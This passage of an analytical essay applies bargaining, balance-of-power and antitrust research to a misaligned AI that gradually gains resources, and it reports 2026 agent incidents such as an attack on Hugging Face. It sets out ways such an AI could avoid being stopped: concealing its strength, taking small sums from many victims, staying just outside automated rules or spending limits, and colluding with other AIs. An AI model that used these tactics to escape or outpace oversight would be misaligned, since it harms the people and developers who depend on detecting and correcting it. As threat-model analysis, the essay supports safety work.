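| 30% to 37.5% | 63 | 66.25 |
| 37.5% to 45% | 56.25 | 59.5 |
| 45% to 52.5% | 49.5 | 52.75 |
| 52.5% to 60% | 42.75 | 46 |

The defender accepts each small step and ends up with the same 46 points that it would have fought to avoid.

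The table makes small steps look safer than they are because it treats each one as the last. A defender that foresaw all four would fight at the start, because fighting gives it 63 points and it would have only 46 after the last step. Slowing the rise can help against such a defender, because the defender does better in the meantime, but dividing the rise into steps doesn't. Suppose the defender values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's, and the rising state demands nothing until it has finished growing. Waiting is better than fighting if the 30-point rise takes a little over seven years.

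Powell's condition also assumes that the defender makes the offers and so keeps everything saved by avoiding war. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands, and a patient defender will fight over smaller shifts in power than Powell's condition implies.

### Why a far-sighted defender may concede each slice

A state that grows by taking things from its rival can choose how much to take at a time, whereas a state with a booming economy can't easily choose how fast it grows. Taking something in slices too thin to be worth a fight is known as "salami tactics", which the economist Thomas Schelling discussed in a 1960 book. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, asked whether this could work against a defender that sees where it leads. In his model, one state claims a share of the territory in each period, and the other accepts or goes to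 war. The territory each state then holds determines its chances in a war in the next period.

For example, suppose each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and the rising state holds 30%. The defender would lose two years of the whole territory's output in a war, and it values next year's output at 90% of this year's. All output from now on is then worth ten times this year's output to the defender. Since it has a 70% chance of winning, fighting is worth 70% of 10, minus 2, or 5 times this year's output.

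Now the rising state demands two more points of territory. If the defender agrees, it gets 68% of this year's output, or 0.68. It can still fight next year, when fighting will be worth 4.8, which is 4.32 in today's terms. The total is again 5, so the defender has no reason to go to war over the two points. The same is true of the next two points a year later, and after 15 years the rising state holds 60%.

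This defender foresees every later slice but concedes anyway, because each concession delays the cost of war by a year, and that delay exactly makes up for its weaker position. A more patient defender will give up less at a time. If it valued next year's output at 95% of this year's, the rising state could take only half a point a year, and the same gain would take 60 years. The defender's patience therefore limits how fast a state can grow through salami tactics.

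The process can also stop by itself. Fearon found that when extra territory adds little to a state's military chances, the concessions usually lead to a stable and roughly equal division. When extra territory adds a lot, a state that starts out well ahead gradually eliminates the other or nearly does.

Growing in small steps is impossible when some gains come only in large pieces. A mountain pass may give whoever controls it a sudden military advantage, and in Fearon's model a patient defender may fight rather than give it up. A jump of any size could be enough to cause a war in that model, but Powell showed that this depends on treating the losses from war as a fixed amount. If war instead destroys a fraction of the benefits, the jump has to be fairly large, at least about 11 points when the fraction is a tenth. For an AI, an administrator's password could be a similar gain, since it may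 open a whole network at once.

A defender can also announce in advance what it will fight over, but Fearon's 1995 article explains that the other side may ignore the warning because defenders that won't fight also want others to believe they will. On 21 July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. A red line becomes credible when the defender backs it with a step that a less determined state wouldn't take, such as mobilising troops despite the expense and danger.

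The defender's strongest response is to commit in advance to fighting over any further slice. In the example, the rising state already holds 30% and would win a war 30% of the time, so it has nothing to gain from a damaging war and should stop. But when the next demand comes, conceding would leave the defender no worse off than fighting, so the rising state may doubt the commitment. Fearon notes that a defender that could make such a commitment would have no need for a preventive war.

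The rising state can also try to reassure its rivals. Fearon points out that it may gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the possibility that other countries would attack the United States if they thought its AI development threatened them. They suggest that the United States could reassure these countries by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

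### Hidden strength and unclear intentions

The discussion so far has assumed that the defender knows how strong its rival will become. In a 2014 paper, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro examined cases where the defender doesn't know this. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces the paper to general readers. If a defender can see a rival starting to arm, the threat of attack may be enough to deter the rival. A rival that can arm in secret has less to fear, and a defender that knows this may attack on suspicion alone.

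With Powell's numbers, the defender should attack if it thinks its rival is more than about 37% likely to be secretly building up. Fighting now gives the defender 63 points. Keeping the peace gives it 73 if the rival isn't growing, but only 46 if the rival is secretly about to gain 30 points. So the defender could be right, by its own calculation, to attack a rival that was probably doing nothing. Debs and Monteiro illustrated their theory with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. The main justification was Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, but investigators later found no stockpiles.

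Secrecy can also harm the state that relies on it. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were confident of winning and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once, partly because Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Japan couldn't prove its strength without revealing how it planned to fight, so it won no concessions before the war.

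Other states grow openly, and their rivals let them. David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) attributes this to leaders' time horizons: leaders tend to put off dealing with distant threats, especially when they are unsure what a rival will want, and they benefit from cooperating in the meantime. Edelstein studied the reactions to imperial Germany, the United States at the start of the twentieth century, Germany between the world wars and the Soviet Union at the start of the Cold War. He concluded that cooperation with rising powers is more common than people expect, although declining states may regret it. On the website Page 99 Test (2017), he gave the example of Britain in the 1920s, which was too occupied with its economic problems to address a possible long-term threat from Germany.

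China is the best-known recent case. From around 1990, its leader Deng Xiaoping advised it to keep a low profile abroad, a policy often summed up as hiding its strength and biding its time. Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate* applies Edelstein's argument to the American response. China had a long time horizon, American leaders had shorter ones, and trade benefited both countries. China's economy grew to about nine times its size in 2001, which paid for a navy that could challenge America's. The United States eventually changed course, and Modern War Institute's *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon* lists the slogans, from a "pivot" to Asia to promises to "get tough" with Beijing.

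The low profile probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. China's economic growth was public, so the policy could conceal only some of its military strength and how it intended to use that strength. China also had nuclear weapons throughout. Under Powell's condition, a defender that would suffer enormous losses in a war would accept even large shifts in power, whatever it thought of the other side's intentions.

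### When the rising party is an AI

At least early on, an AI's position differs most from China's in how little the defender loses by acting. A company that suspects one of its agents can usually switch it off and use another. If stopping the AI destroys 1 point out of 100 instead of 10, the largest step a defender would accept falls from about 11 points to about 1. Each of the four 7.5-point steps would now provoke a response, so the AI would need to divide the same rise into 30 steps. The defender also needs much less evidence, since it should act if it thinks a hidden 30-point gain is more than about 3.4% likely, compared with 37% before.

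So growing in small steps would not by itself give a newly deployed AI much protection from anyone who recognised what it was doing. It would also have to hide its gains or get them with permission. Getting permission is closer to Edelstein's cases, because a company profits from giving a reliable agent a larger budget, and its managers may care more about this year's results than about a danger that might never appear. The 3.4% threshold would also be hard to apply. A company that acted whenever its suspicion reached that level would be wrong about 97 times in 100, and managers who kept switching off useful agents needlessly might soon stop responding to warnings.

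An AI can also take small amounts from many different victims, which a state seizing territory from one neighbour can't do. A firm that would have to spend $1,000 to investigate a $200 loss has little reason to pursue it, even if fifty other firms have lost the same amount. Perhaps nobody sees the total. This works until the victims share information, much as states do when they ally against a rising power.

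Stopping the AI would do little damage at first, but the damage would probably grow. People might have to shut down the internet to remove an AI that had copied itself widely, according to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* If stopping an AI would destroy 30 points out of 100, the defender would accept a single step of up to about 43 points. The early steps are therefore the riskiest for the AI, and a defender that plans ahead should be least tolerant when the AI has taken very little.

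*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives another reason to act early. In its model, people have leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them only while it depends on what they supply, or while they can inflict losses that are large compared with what it produces. Suppose people need 20% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and this share would also maintain the workforce and institutions the AI uses. If people can't inflict losses on the AI, trade can leave both sides better off only while the AI without them would produce less than 80% of what it produces with them. Past that point, even a peaceful agreement would leave people worse off than before AI existed. Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, so the model doesn't show when, or whether, people would lose their leverage.

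An AI could be more likely to provoke a response if its capabilities grow quickly. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects AI capabilities to increase in jumps as developers add data and computing power, and perhaps faster if AI systems can improve themselves. He also says these capabilities are hard to measure. He proposes limiting how fast they grow and monitoring them better, which would make the steps smaller and easier to see. His analysis covers AIs with roughly human-level power, because he thinks much weaker ones pose little risk and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. An AI that has only begun to gather resources would be well below that range.

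A fast rise provokes preventive action only if somebody sees it coming. In Powell's example, once the rising side has reached 60%, the defender would get 36 points by fighting and 46 by giving in, so it gives in. The size of one step therefore depends on how often the defender checks and how quickly it can respond. An AI that gained four points a month would gain 12 between quarterly reviews. That is enough to justify a fight if the reviewers predict it, but by the next review it will already have happened. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that experts disagree about how likely people are to notice in time. In the recorded cases of AI agents, the delays ranged from about a day to three months.

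Constant monitoring also burdens the defender. Powell quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 about deterring the Soviet Union. Eisenhower worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would push the United States into war or some form of dictatorship, and he thought the country might have to consider starting a war at the best moment. A developer that had to guard against a suspicious model for as long as it ran might similarly prefer to retire it, which would do far less harm than a war.

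Companies can also make the kind of advance commitment that states find difficult. A program can cancel an agent's passwords after its first unauthorised transfer, however small, so nobody has to decide whether one more small loss is worth a dispute. The commitment is credible as long as managers can't easily override it for an agent that earns them a lot of money. But such a rule covers only what its designers thought to forbid. An AI that knew the rule could take whatever fell just outside it, just as firms can keep their purchases of rivals below the size that they must report to competition authorities. The rule also wouldn't limit permissions that people had willingly given the agent.

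## When rivals combine against a rising power

An AI that steals a little from each of fifty firms may be safe as long as no firm thinks its own loss worth pursuing, but it is less safe once the firms compare their losses. States have had the same problem with rivals that grow too strong for any one of them, and international relations scholars call the usual remedy balancing. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, from external balancing, in which states form alliances. For a company that suspects an AI, internal balancing would mean better monitoring and security, and external balancing would mean sharing evidence with competitors, banks and governments and acting with them.

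### Power, threat and a three-way duel

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known version of balance-of-power theory in 1979. States have no government above them, so each must secure its own survival, and a state strong enough to dominate the rest is a danger whatever it intends. Waltz expected the others to arm or ally against it, and he thought a balance would tend to form even if no state was aiming for one.

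Stephen Walt argued in the 1980s that states balance against threats, and that a state's power is only part of what makes it threatening. It also matters how near the state is, how well its forces are suited to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This helps explain why so many rich countries sided with the United States in the Cold War, although it was stronger than the Soviet Union. Waltz's theory predicts that people would respond to the amount of resources an AI held, but on Walt's, an AI that earned its money by selling useful services and had no weapons might worry almost nobody.

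A leader can suffer even when its rivals make no agreement, as a well-known puzzle about a three-player gun duel shows. The first player always hits, the second hits 80% of the time and the third 50%. They draw lots for the order and fire in turn until one is left. The two best shots fire at each other, since each is the other's greatest danger, and the worst shot does best to fire into the air until one of the other two is dead. The best shot survives only 30% of the time, and the worst shot about 52%.

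If the other two mistake the best shot for the worst, they fire at each other while he misses on purpose. When one of them dies, he shoots next and always wins. Hiding his ability raises his chance of winning from 30% to 100%, so an AI that expected others to combine against it would have a strong reason to look weak.

Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, is closer to real politics. Seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and no rule makes them keep their promises. A player normally needs 18 of the map's 34 supply centres to win. In June 2025, Alex Duffy of Every, an American media company, reported on games between language models. In one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when OpenAI's o3 organised a secret coalition against it. o3 persuaded Gemini's ally, Claude Opus 4, to join by promising a four-way draw, which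 the contest didn't allow. o3 then betrayed Opus and won.

The models combined against the front-runner, but the coalition only replaced one winner with another. People who relied on one AI to organise resistance to a second could likewise end up replacing one dominant AI with another. One game is weak evidence of what language models usually do, and their training data probably included a great deal of advice about Diplomacy, where stopping the leader is standard play. Every player can also see how large each power is on the board, so the others could tell when they had to act.

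### What happened in Europe and elsewhere

Coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Scholars long tested balance-of-power theory, which predicts such coalitions, mainly on modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reported eight case studies from other times and places, covering more than 2,000 years. The cases in the companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), include Assyria, the Greek city-states that faced Persia, the rise of Rome, and ancient India and China.

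The results don't fit any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. Rome came to dominate the Mediterranean, and the state of Qin conquered all its Chinese rivals. Eight chosen cases are enough to refute a universal rule, but not to show how often balancing works. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), written by a reviewer of four books on the subject, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory can't survive the evidence, though a weak version might.

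Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the past five centuries great powers often combined against a leading power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. Great powers were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it. When sea power was more concentrated, the coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. In an earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they noted that great powers balanced against land powers approaching hegemony but not against weaker leading land powers, and they doubted that either pattern would generalise to other systems.

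The 2010 article gives its explanation in a passage reprinted in *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a post on the political blog American Power. A large army can cross a border, seize land and depose a government. A sea power has a smaller army and mostly wants markets. Other states may resent its terms of trade, but they fear invasion far more, and they can gain from its protection and from the trading system it maintains.

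An AI that gathers money, customers and permissions looks more like a sea power than a land power, which weakens the case of premise 4's critics. People might work with it for years because it was useful. But neighbours tolerated the historical sea powers partly because those powers had little wish to govern them. A misaligned AI might look like a trading power only until it had other options. Britain's rivals also knew roughly how many ships it had, and none of Levy and Thompson's cases involves a leader whose strength was mostly hidden, as an AI's might be.

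### Why threatened parties fail to combine

Even when everybody sees the danger, each party may prefer to let the others deal with it. Suppose a rising power will take 10 points from each of five neighbours, and any three of them can stop it if each gives up 3 points. Every neighbour would rather give up 3 points than lose 10, but would most like three others to do it instead. If they can't coordinate, one stable outcome is for each to join with a probability of about 66%, which makes joining and staying out equally good for each of them. The coalition then falls short about 22% of the time.

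If the sacrifice required to join rises to 4 points, even that outcome disappears. A neighbour's decision makes the difference only when exactly two of the other four join, which happens at most 37.5% of the time if they decide independently and each joins with the same probability. Joining therefore saves a neighbour at most 3.75 points on average, less than the 4 it gives up. Nobody joins without some assurance that enough others will, although all five would gain from a coalition of three.

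A rising power can also buy off individual members of the coalition against it. In the traditional account by the Chinese historian Sima Qian, the Qin minister Zhang Yi promised the state of Chu 600 li of land (a li was a few hundred metres) if it broke its alliance with Qi. Chu broke the alliance, and Zhang Yi then claimed to have offered only six li. Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BC.

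Some states side with a rising power without being tricked. Schweller (1994) argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that states often join the stronger side because they hope to gain from it, not just because they are afraid. In 1939 the Soviet Union took eastern Poland under a pact with Germany, which invaded the Soviet Union two years later. An AI with money or useful skills could make offers that might be worth taking even for a firm or government that suspected it, because the recipient would get the whole benefit while everyone shared the danger.

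Disunity inside a country can also keep it from responding to a threat. In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller calls it underbalancing when a state fails to recognise a dangerous threat, chooses not to react or reacts feebly. He thought fragmented states were most prone to it, and he traces the problem to whether leaders agree about the threat, whether they are divided among themselves, whether society is divided, and whether the government fears losing office. According to a review of the book in E-International Relations, he counts a case only if the aggressor can't be appeased and the state's efforts are essential to stopping it, so a state that stays out because others can manage is not underbalancing.

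Rivals may also be too focused on each other to combine against a rising power. Britain and France took no action when Prussia became a great power in the middle of the eighteenth century, because each was more concerned with the other. AI companies competing for customers, and governments competing for the lead in AI, could easily overlook a system that belongs to none of them.

Late recognition may be the biggest obstacle to combining against an AI. States can't ally against a power they don't know is rising, and an army near the border is much easier to notice than stolen passwords. Christiano expects the world to become harder for people to understand as numerous, fast AI systems with deep expertise take over more of the work. People would then depend on AI systems for the information they need to decide when to combine, and those systems might have a reason to leave something out.

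### Copying the AI's strategy

People wouldn't need to stop a rising AI if they could keep up with it. Christiano discusses this possibility in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence that its holder can decide how to use later.

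The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the theory of two-player games. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy too. Christiano relies on a different result, by Jessica Taylor, about coalitions in games where the total payoff is fixed. Suppose the world's resources are divided into 100 equal shares, with people holding 99 and a misaligned AI holding one. If people use the AI's strategy for each of their shares, no share has an advantage, so each gets on average a hundredth of the influence over the future, and people keep 99%.

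Taylor's theorems are much narrower than this picture suggests. One covers only a very specific kind of game, and another requires a coalition of a certain size that knows the other players' strategies. The assumption therefore rests mostly on intuition, but the intuition fits the accumulate-first strategy unusually well, because a plan to gain money, computing power and allies and decide later is far easier to copy than a long, subtle plot.

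The researcher Wei Dai found the word "assumption" confusing, because Christiano seemed to be proposing a goal, which was to work on making it true. Christiano replied that he had meant something to adopt for the sake of an argument, such as an argument that a proposed AI design would turn out acceptably. He agreed that the goal could use a better name. A forum critic called the assumption more or less totally false. Christiano himself listed eleven ways in which it could fail, counting the failure to align AI at all. Several of these concern differences between the two sides:

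- **Threats.** An AI could threaten people with a pandemic or a food shortage, and people couldn't make the same threat in return, because the AI doesn't eat or fall ill.
- **Coordination.** One AI can follow a single strategy, while the people who hold the 99% argue, obey different laws and have different aims.
- **Caution.** Developers may make their own AI systems safer at some cost in performance, for example by having people approve their decisions.

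Small differences in growth take a long time to matter. If people's resources grow by 10% a year and the AI's by 20%, the AI needs about 53 years to go from 1% of the total to half. If the AI's resources grow by 50% a year instead, it needs about 15 years.

People might also hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, which Christiano said particularly concerned him. He considered this worse than just declining to compete, because it adds to the AI's influence. If people gave away 5% of their holdings this way each year, their share would fall from 99% to below half in 14 years, even if the AI stole nothing and its resources grew no faster than theirs. The permissions that companies willingly give to agents are a likely form of this, and copying the AI's strategy offers no protection from it.

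Wei Dai's main objection was that the AI systems doing the copying would be held back by their users' mistakes. Developers want these systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and respect what their users want now. An AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that is free to pursue the same user's long-term interests as skilfully as it can, and unaligned AIs could exploit the difference. People may also be unable to understand a complex strategy well enough to approve copying it.

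Christiano replied that an AI could respect a user's short-term preferences while following broad instructions. A user could tell it to make money and make sure the user stays in control of it, or simply to acquire flexible influence on the user's behalf. The user wouldn't have to know which resources were useful, because developers would have the AI learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement would include whatever unaligned systems knew. Wei Dai thought this stretched the idea of short-term preferences. He suspected Christiano used a narrow version when arguing that the system would be safe and a broad one when arguing that it would be competitive.

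The disagreement is about whether people can safely let AIs accumulate influence for them. An AI that gathers flexible influence for its user is following the accumulate-first strategy, and the user has to trust it to hand that influence over. If developers can't tell an aligned AI from one that only appears aligned, copying the strategy could give the 99% to the systems they were trying to keep up with.

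### Which side other AIs would take

An AI might attempt a takeover when many other AI systems exist, and people would want some of them as allies. Suppose people hold 40% of the total power, three AIs with different goals hold 20% each, and any coalition with more than half can impose its terms. People need only one AI to join them, while the AIs must all agree to win without people. One standard measure of a party's bargaining power is the share of all possible joining orders in which its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. By this measure, people have half the bargaining power, more than their 40% share of total power, and each AI has one sixth.

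That advantage disappears if the AIs act as one. Three copies of one system, or three systems that share a goal because they had similar training, would hold 60% between them, and people would have no rival AI to bargain with. Much therefore depends on how closely different AIs' goals and decisions are linked. The evidence so far is mixed. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models shared passwords during the attack on Hugging Face, but in Andon Labs' simulated street, the AI shopkeepers kept breaking their truces.

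People could also pay AIs to stay on their side. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that a misaligned AI that strongly dislikes risk would cooperate instead of rebelling for very small payments, perhaps about 10 cents a day. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning $1 million by rebelling and gets nothing if it fails. An AI that cares only about its average winnings would want at least $100,000 not to try. But an AI whose satisfaction levels off quickly, reaching 63% of its maximum at $100, would accept about $11, and a larger prize would hardly change that.

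Such offers work only if AIs believe them, and an AI can't sue a company that breaks its word. One argument for trusting people is that AIs would also want secure property. If a group of AIs took everything people owned, each member would have reason to fear being next, much as seizing all the wealth of people over 80 would alarm 70-year-olds. This gives AIs a reason to keep the rules that protect people, but only while each expects to need protection. An AI that expected to become the strongest would gain little from those rules, and a group could decide to respect property only among its own members.

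### How institutions reacted in 2026

The agent incidents of 2026 give some idea of how quickly people respond to a serious warning, and they show what companies and governments were willing to give up after one. They don't test how rivals would combine against an AI that is trying to take over, since the agents seem mostly to have wanted to finish their tasks.

Companies acted first. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which had disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations, then announced a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training.

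Competitors didn't agree to slow down together. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down. A company can admit evaluators without falling behind, but it loses ground if it slows down alone. Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in February, and no longer intended to pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

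| Response | What the parties gave up or promised | How binding it was |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of some training, and a delay to its largest planned run until 28 August | Its own decision |
| Anthropic, August | Several weeks of higher-risk training, and outside tests of its models' hacking ability | Its own decision |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, September | Promised to admit outside evaluators | Public pledges |
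| OpenAI, late September | Paused training of its latest models and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Training to resume when OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
| United States and China, 25 September | Agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue | A diplomatic commitment to talk |
| Six companies and President Trump, 29 September | Promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Voluntary and legally unenforceable |

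OpenAI's second pause was the biggest sacrifice among these responses. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the pause followed the discovery that agents had probed American government websites. During the pause, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's rivals gained from its caution without sharing the sacrifice, as the neighbours in the five-state example do when another state makes it.

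The White House accord came 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. It did not limit how fast the companies could build more capable systems, and Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

The US–China channel is the nearest thing to external balancing, because it links two governments that regard each other as rivals. It could help one country respond sooner after the other discovers a dangerous AI. But a government would have to admit that it, or one of its companies, had lost control of a system, and the admission could help its rival. The American account called the agreement a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

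## How competition law responds to gradual market power

Governments have barely begun to decide how they would respond to an AI that was growing too powerful, but they have dealt with overly powerful firms for more than a century. Economists can count a firm's purchases, date the lawsuits against it and see what it kept afterwards. Competition law is therefore the best-documented test of premise 4, that an agent can hold its gains without provoking a response that stops it.

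### When the authorities can step in

American authorities have two main chances to act against a growing firm. The first comes when it wants to merge with another. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, firms planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait 10 to 30 days before completing it. The agencies can go to court to stop the deal, or let it through if the firms sell part of the business. The second comes when a firm already dominates its market, and authorities can sue it for using illegal means to gain or keep that position.

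A firm can legally be large and can legally grow by selling something better. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's version of the principle: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." The government therefore has to prove that a dominant firm shut rivals out, which can take years. This part of the law would do little to restrain an AI that won customers by doing good work.

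Before 1976, many firms merged quietly, hoping that by the time anyone noticed it would be impractical to separate them. El Paso Natural Gas, for example, bought its only potential rival in one market, and the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times (Stapp, 2019, *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*). Premerger notification lets the agencies stop a deal while doing so still destroys very little, which is when Powell's condition for preventive action is easiest to meet.

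### Mergers too small to report

The Act has always exempted small deals. The limit was originally about $10–15 million. It rose to $50 million in 2001, has grown with the economy since 2005, and is now about $134 million.

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used the 2001 jump in the reporting threshold as a natural experiment. He compared mergers that firms no longer had to report with larger ones that they still did, before and after the change. Within each group, he compared same-industry mergers, which are more likely to harm competition, with other mergers. Notifications fell by 70% overall, and investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero. Same-industry mergers among those deals rose sharply. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) puts the increase at 324 mergers a year.

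Wollmann attributes effectively all of the increase to firms responding to weaker scrutiny. If so, notification had worked mostly by deterring firms from proposing deals they expected the agencies to block. Monitoring of AI agents might work similarly, in which case the number of thefts it catches would be a poor measure of how many it prevents.

Stapp accepted that the higher limit led to more mergers but not that they did any harm. Wollmann had classified firms by broad industry codes, and two firms with the same code may not compete at all. In 52 of 80 cartel prosecutions from the 1970s, the industry code covered at least 100 times as much commerce as the cartel affected. The agencies had also blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after, too few to show whether enforcement had weakened.

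Later work on kidney dialysis answers part of this objection, because patients need treatment several times a week and so use a clinic close to home. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann studied about 4,000 changes in the ownership of American clinics between 1996 and 2017. About half had to be reported to regulators. The FTC forced the firms to sell clinics in nearly 90% of the reportable deals that would have made a local market highly concentrated. It almost never did so for exempt deals, even when one firm ended up with every clinic in the area.

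After deals that were exempt from reporting and greatly increased concentration, dialysis patients' survival fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share who were hospitalized rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring every dialysis deal to be reported would have brought about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. He concludes that the agencies' main problem was a lack of timely information, since they enforced the law well when they knew about a deal in advance.

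Prescription drugs show a similar pattern. Feng, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Mergers that Matter*, found that net prices rose by 60% on average after acquisitions too small to report, and by a small and statistically insignificant amount after reportable ones. But US hospital prices have risen about as much after reported mergers as after unreported ones.

### Staying under the line on purpose

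Firms might benefit from the exemption only because their deals happen to be small. To show that firms aim for the exemption, researchers look for an unusual number of deals priced just below the limit. Wollmann decided against this test because buyers and sellers like round numbers. His data contained 293 deals at exactly $50 million and fewer than a dozen in each of the narrow price bands around it. He also noted that the Act forbids firms from manipulating a price to avoid notification.

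John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart ran the test on American deals from 2001 to 2019, when the reporting limit moved nearly every year and was usually not a round number. They write in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) that deals clustered just below the limit and that the cluster moved with it each year. They found no cluster in hotels and property, where firms never have to report, or around the following year's limit.

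Their study also shows how firms do it. The buyer offers a lower price up front and makes up for it with benefits that the reporting rule doesn't fully count, such as a job for the seller's chief executive or extra payments if the business does well later. These payments leave room for judgement about what the deal is worth. An AI under a spending limit might similarly ask a supplier for free credit or extra permissions instead of making a larger purchase.

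Firms can also avoid attention by not publishing the price of a merger. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that about 60% of more than 123,000 American mergers had no published price. After the reporting limit rose, these mergers increased by nearly 50% relative to those with a published price. The timing suggests that some firms left out the price to avoid the agencies' notice, though researchers had usually assumed that firms did so when a deal was too minor to matter.

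### Buying rivals before they become rivals

Some purchases add nothing to what a firm can do. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects as they passed between companies. Projects bought by a firm that already had a similar drug were 23.4% less likely to continue in development than projects bought by a firm that didn't, although the two groups had looked alike before the purchase.

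The drug company Questcor had a monopoly on a treatment for infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor and didn't develop it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their data, or about 46–63 a year, were meant to end a competing project. Purchases of overlapping projects, unlike other purchases, clustered just below the size at which deals must be reported to antitrust authorities.

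"Killer Acquisitions", a study of drug company takeovers, found that buyers were less likely to continue developing a drug if it overlapped with their own products. Dropping the weaker projects of a large portfolio doesn't seem to explain this, because the pattern also appeared among sellers with only one drug. Hiring the sellers' scientists doesn't seem to explain it either, because only 22% of them moved to the buyer. The effect on society as a whole is still unclear, because the prospect of selling to a large firm may encourage people to start drug companies.

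A list of an agent's resources may therefore not show all that it has gained through the accumulate-first strategy. An AI that persuaded its employer to cancel a monitoring contract would have no more money or computing power than before, but it would be harder to stop.

### Many small purchases by one buyer

A firm can also grow by buying small rivals one after another. The agencies often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares. A merger raises it by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If a firm with 20% of a market buys twenty rivals that have 1% each, the first purchase raises the index by 40 points and the last by 78. The American agencies' 2023 guidelines presumed harm when a deal added more than 100 points in a concentrated market, so no single purchase would reach that threshold. Together, the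 purchases would add 1,180 points, more than the 800 that the firm would add by buying one rival with a 20% share.

Researchers have found signs that firms responded to the higher limit in this way. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* covers the two decades after the 2001 change and compares industries that the change affected more with those it affected less. The mix of deals shifted towards repeat buyers and same-industry purchases, but also towards larger deals, a shift that firms trying to stay below the limit would not produce. Other countries have relaxed their rules too, and ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023) reports that many of them show similar unreported consolidation.

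The agencies can examine a series of acquisitions as a whole. The 2023 merger guidelines said the agencies might do so, and that year the FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners over more than a dozen purchases of Texas medical practices, which had begun about eleven years earlier.

Random checks could catch a serial buyer sooner. If the agencies reviewed a random 5% of small deals, a firm making thirty such purchases would have about a 79% chance of at least one review, and it couldn't lower that chance by adjusting the deal prices. A developer could check its agents' small transactions in the same way. An agent could stay just under a fixed spending limit, but that wouldn't help it avoid random checks.

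### Buying shares before anyone has to know

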